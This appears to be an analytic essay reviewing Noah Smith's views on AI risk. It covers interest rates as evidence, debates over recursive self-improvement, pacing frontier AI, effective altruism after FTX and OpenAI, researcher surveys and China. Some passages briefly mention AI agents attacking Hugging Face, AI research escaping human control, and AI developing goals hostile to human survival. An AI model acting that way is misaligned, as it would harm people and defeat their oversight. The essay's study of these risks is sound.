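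In the textbook model of saving, under a common assumption about how people value extra consumption, the real interest rate is roughly people's impatience plus the growth rate they expect. If impatience is 1 percent a year, the rate is 3 percent when expected growth is 2 percent, and 21 percent when expected growth is 20 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 5 percent would add about five percentage points.

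Smith was doubtful when the hosts raised this with him. He first asked who would want to borrow if the world were about to end. They answered that someone might have a project that pays off before then, and that savers would demand a high rate to put off spending. He granted that this was probably true. More fundamentally, he doesn't trust economists' models of real interest rates, because too many poorly understood forces affect those rates. He accepted only that markets show no consensus that transformative AI is coming. He said stock prices showed the same thing, since they were consistent with fairly robust growth but not with a "god machine".

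The best reply to Halperin's argument is that interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong. Smith thought that people might suddenly decide that transformative AI is real. Until then, the value of low rates as evidence depends on how well investors understand AI research.

Interest rates are also an indirect test of an intelligence explosion, because AI could become vastly more capable while regulation and a shortage of suitable land hold back the building of houses and factories. Smith thinks such bottlenecks make it unlikely that the economy will grow by more than 20 percent in any of the next twenty years. If he is right, investors could expect superintelligence without expecting the boom that would push rates up sharply.

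### The evidence in November 2026

In his post of 20 November 2026, Smith set out the main evidence on each side. He summarizes Naam as arguing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also sees no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

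The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are skeptical for similar reasons. They find that progress has accelerated but argue that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of RSI and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, companies have been getting faster progress by rapidly increasing their budgets, which they can't do forever.

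METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, came to a different view after studying Anthropic's internal data. It reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had sped up in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent.

The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase in speed, though people can easily mistake it for a share of all progress. If progress had gone from 10 units a year to 15, AI would account for four of the extra five units, or a little over a quarter of the total. Smith points out that METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders have to guess how far to trust the result. Even if METR is right, it has found one acceleration. An explosion would require the faster progress to produce a further acceleration, and the rising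 costs that Garicano and Imas describe are one reason it might not.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host, expects superintelligence by 2030. In the essay Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI added unreliably in 2023 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In both fields, he says, AI can practice thousands of times on tasks whose results can be checked.

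The researcher Cindy Wu objected that defining what to measure is most of the work of building AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggested measuring how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on pre-1700 writing could work out general relativity. He also described a study he had funded of training data from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through filtering and machine-generated text, which ordinary AI researchers know how to produce.

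Patel's measures answer part of Wu's objection. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, though, because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, while a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works on one. AI could therefore become an excellent researcher and still spend much of its time waiting for chips, which is Naam's point about resources.

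The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will speed up research much. He notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will still do the work that is hard to specify as a task.

Mowshowitz takes the possibility of an explosion much more seriously, though he was writing about the METR report, not replying to Smith. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under". He thinks some people have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. But he has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well if it did arrive then, and he concludes that "we need more time." Earlier, in *AI #193*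 (2026), he pointed to a warning in the filing for Anthropic's share sale that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

### Whether pacing would help

Smith thinks that whether AI progress will be steady or explosive may be the wrong thing to argue about. He argues that pacing frontier AI development gives people time to prepare if progress is steady, but will fail if there is an explosion. His main fear is a terrorist with an obedient AI, who could be just as deadly after years of steady progress as after an explosion.

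His claim about pacing conflates two different times at which people might slow down. As Smith describes the proposal, its supporters want to slow AI progress so that RSI never causes an explosion, which would require acting before AI research can run without people. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related point that agreements to share power, or reforms to slow-moving institutions, are possible only if people work on them before an explosion starts. Whether an explosion is near therefore matters a great deal, because it determines how soon people would have to slow down.

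Narayanan's argument suggests that the limit might apply to AI research with no human in the loop. He is skeptical of an intelligence explosion, but he thinks such research could upset the balance of control between people and AI. He would rather regulate it than limit compute or superintelligence. Such a rule would matter most if he is wrong that people will remain a bottleneck anyway, since otherwise it would restrict little.

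Smith's argument about slowing down is stronger once an intelligence explosion has begun. Each week of a pause would then prevent more progress than at any earlier time, but a company that ignored the pause would also gain more. Governments might have only days to notice what was happening and stop every company at once.

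## Smith on effective altruism and the AI-safety movement

Smith has said little publicly about effective altruism itself. His most direct remark, to Empiricrafting, was the one about "EA people on Less Wrong" who expect a god machine. It concerns AI forecasts and doesn't show what he thinks of the movement's charities or its part in the scandals at FTX and OpenAI. He has said much more about people who warn of superintelligence, especially Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he faults them mainly for failing to persuade anyone in power.

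### The defense of effective altruism after FTX and OpenAI

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known effective altruists and had set out to get rich quickly so he could give the money away. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, effective altruism's reputation plunged along with his fortune. In *Sadly, FTX*, Mowshowitz asked, among many other things, who had known what and when.

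A year later OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Two of the three independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the EA movement. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI*, his LessWrong account of the events, that the board could either fire Altman or watch him turn the company into "a personal empire". One reader objected that a board has many options between those extremes.

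Alexander published *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on Astral Codex Ten later that month. He answered critics in general, from socialists to Silicon Valley, and didn't mention Smith. He wrote that these critics agreed only that effective altruists had never done anything except endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the OpenAI affair.

Alexander replied with a list of what the effective altruism (EA) movement had funded or done. The main item was about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. Most of that number comes from the Against Malaria Foundation, which says it has prevented 185,000 deaths and gets most of its money through GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to EA. Alexander put the current rate at about 50,000 lives a year, more than the 44,000 Americans who would be saved each year by ending gun violence, curing AIDS and melanoma, and preventing an attack on the scale of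 9/11.

He admitted that both scandals were bad but doubted that they outweighed the good of saving even a single person. His own figures make this hard to believe. He cited an estimate that one malaria charity can prevent a death for $5,000. At that price, a scandal that costs such charities $5,000 in donations offsets one life saved, and a scandal that costs them $1 billion offsets all 200,000. He didn't estimate how much the movement had lost in donations, and the harm to FTX's customers would add to that loss.

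Some effective altruists were not convinced either. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (Pablo, 2023) is an Effective Altruism Forum post linking to Alexander's essay. A commenter there, elifland, agreed that EA had done some really good things but said Alexander had not shown that it was good for the world on balance. He pointed out that most of the movement's leaders probably rank global catastrophes, and AI in particular, above malaria, so by their own priorities EA's effect on AI could outweigh everything else on Alexander's list.

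That effect is hard to judge. Alexander credits EA with helping to found Anthropic and with developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He notes that many people consider this method the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Anyone who thinks companies are racing toward a dangerous technology could count both as harms.

Alexander also answered the critic Lyman Stone in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Stone On EA*. Stone had found that charitable giving was only slightly above average in San Francisco and Boston, where people search for EA most often. This is a weak test, because effective altruists are a tiny share of either city and could give away half their income without changing its average much.

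### How Smith thinks the movement should argue

In December 2025 Smith wrote that he could hardly believe he had just had a productive conversation about AI safety. A few months later he told Shapira that people in Washington always begin by asking him, "You're not with the Yudkowsky people, are you?" He called Yudkowsky and Shapira's record of changing policy "nil", and said that the existence of Yudkowsky's followers had "massively raised P(Doom)".

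Smith argues that policymakers don't take drastic action against dangers they have never seen. For years before 9/11, he said, people warned the government that terrorists might fly planes into buildings, and nobody acted. He therefore thinks that the more clearly advocates explain superintelligence, the less likely Washington is to act, even if they are completely right.

Smith advised Shapira to decide which policy would most reduce the danger, and then work out what would persuade officials to adopt it. He suggested starting with bioterrorism that uses AI agents like those people already use, because it resembles things that have happened. An official who worries about that might later worry about superintelligence, but Smith doesn't believe anyone would worry about superintelligence and dismiss engineered viruses.

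Shapira replied that some people in Washington support Yudkowsky's message, though not all of them will say so publicly. He also thought good policy was unlikely as long as nearly everyone's estimate of the danger was far too low, so he would rather argue about the estimate. Smith told him that Shapira would never raise it enough.

Smith's advice has a drawback he didn't discuss. An official's reason for acting also shapes what the official does. An official frightened of engineered viruses might make DNA suppliers check their customers, which would help against Smith's terrorist but wouldn't slow the development of superintelligence. Advocates of a pause would still have to make the argument Smith told them to put off.

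He also accused Yudkowsky's group of focusing on superintelligence "to the exclusion of other threats". This is a poor description of EA as a whole, because effective altruists were working on Smith's greatest fear years before he described it. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten list of EA's work includes tens of millions of dollars for pandemic preparedness before Covid and help in organizing SecureDNA, a consortium that helps DNA-synthesis companies avoid selling bioweapons to terrorists.

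"Nil" is also inaccurate if it applies to the wider movement. Alexander credits EA with helping the British government set up its Frontier AI Taskforce, and guesses that it also helped bring about President Biden's 2023 measures on AI safety. Smith could answer that little of this lasted in Washington, where Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office.

The argument about tactics rests on a disagreement about evidence. Smith told Shapira that technologies tend to be most dangerous during their "growing pains". He thinks that by about 1982 governments had built enough nuclear weapons to bring down civilization, and that they then cut their arsenals. Industrial societies felled forests and poisoned rivers before they began to protect them. Shapira doubted that AI would follow any of these patterns. Smith conceded that nobody is an expert in things that have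 never happened, but he still trusts history more than thought experiments about "paperclip maximizers", imaginary AIs that turn everything, including people, into paperclips.

History is a reasonable place to start, but all of Smith's examples come from a civilization that survived, so they can't show how often civilizations fail to survive. Smith himself says the nuclear arms race might have ended differently. A thought experiment can describe a danger with no precedent, although it can't show how likely that danger is.

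### Coxon's resignation

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that the danger was real and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

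When Smith wrote about the resignation five days later, Coxon's post had 170 million views on X. Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for pacing frontier AI development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had quickly agreed.

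Smith was puzzled that people listened this time, because other researchers had been resigning with similar warnings since Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. He suggested three possible reasons: AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, or AI had become so much smarter that everyone could see it.

These events fit only part of what Smith had told Shapira. He had predicted that people would wait for a small version of the danger, and the attack was one. But he had also said that talk of superintelligence puts policymakers off. Coxon talked about it as bluntly as Yudkowsky does, and a senator then proposed to ban superintelligence by name. Probably the attack and the visible progress made people ready to listen, and the talk of superintelligence did not drive them away.

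The missing pieces in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* are fear among skeptics and fear in China. He wants both to be "properly scared", which puts him on the movement's side about how much alarm there should be. He had told Shapira that he now thought the public wasn't scared enough, though a couple of years earlier he would have said its level of fear was about right.

Smith still disagrees with much of the movement about what to fear. He worries more about a murderer with an obedient AI than about superintelligence itself. According to the hosts' summary of his Empiricrafting interview, he is reassured that today's AI derives from human thought and did not evolve as an alien agent in a digital environment.

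### Two surveys of AI researchers

Smith cited a 2024 paper by Katja Grace and colleagues to show that researchers' fears had never been secret. He reported that the median researcher gave "doom" a probability of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and that the average was between 15 and 20 percent. The average is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

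*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* largely confirms Smith's figures. The 2,778 researchers it covers answered in late 2023, not in 2024 as Smith wrote. Grace and her colleagues used three wordings to ask for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The medians were 5, 5 and 10 percent, and the averages were 16.2, 14.4 and 19.4 percent, so one average falls just below Smith's range. He also wrote that more than half saw a "significant chance" of such an outcome. If "significant" means at least 10 percent, that is true for only one of the three wordings.

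Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, used a later edition of the survey, from 2024, with 1,580 respondents. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the median was at least 10 percent, the top of Smith's range. Also, 72 percent said that AI safety research should have a higher priority.

The two surveys are good evidence that concern is common among people who build or study AI, but much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting what a superintelligence would do. Smith wrote that the researchers "may or may not be right".

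### Skeptics who suspect a sales pitch

Some skeptics aren't frightened by AI companies' warnings because they think the warnings are self-interested. In his post of 15 October, Alexander described three versions of this suspicion: that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting the public from more immediate harms, or seeking rules that would leave the market to a few large firms. He called all three "clearly false".

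He argued first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Most of the researchers in the survey were academics with no company affiliation, and several of the most alarmed people gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up millions. The survey percentages that Alexander quotes show that many researchers with nothing to sell are worried, but they don't compare academics with company staff, so they can't establish that both groups are equally worried.

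He argued next that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate instead of racing, and he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories. His 2026 call for pacing therefore continues an old concern.

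This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that he wants rules that favor large firms, because a person can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer regulations that suit his own company. Alexander argued last that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Smith had made a similar point in March, when he mocked the companies' sales pitch.

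Fear also has drawbacks. Smith assured Shapira that people would not become too scared any time soon. A few weeks later, on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the arrest of a twenty-year-old who had written online about existential risk, and a protest crowd small enough to fit in a couple of commuter-train cars. One attack is weak evidence that warnings about AI cause violence, but advocates who set out to frighten people should take the possibility seriously.

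### Whether China is scared

China matters because many Americans argue that the United States can't slow AI development unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, often heard this argument from people in the AI industry who also admitted that they were not China experts. Smith raised a related worry early in the year in the Noahpinion post, where he doubted that laboratories "including in China" would keep people involved in virus research once full automation made the laboratories more competitive.

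At first, events supported his view that China was not scared enough. Lee (2026) reported in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Trump also opposed restraint, calling efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

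By November, official language in China had changed somewhat. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) described an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Four days after the article appeared, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. On 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

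The *Qiushi* article is about the kind of unprecedented danger that Smith thought could not move officials. So far, officials have only talked about it. The article may express only the journal's own opinion, and it doesn't call for a slowdown. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would bring it closer to the process *Qiushi* warned about.
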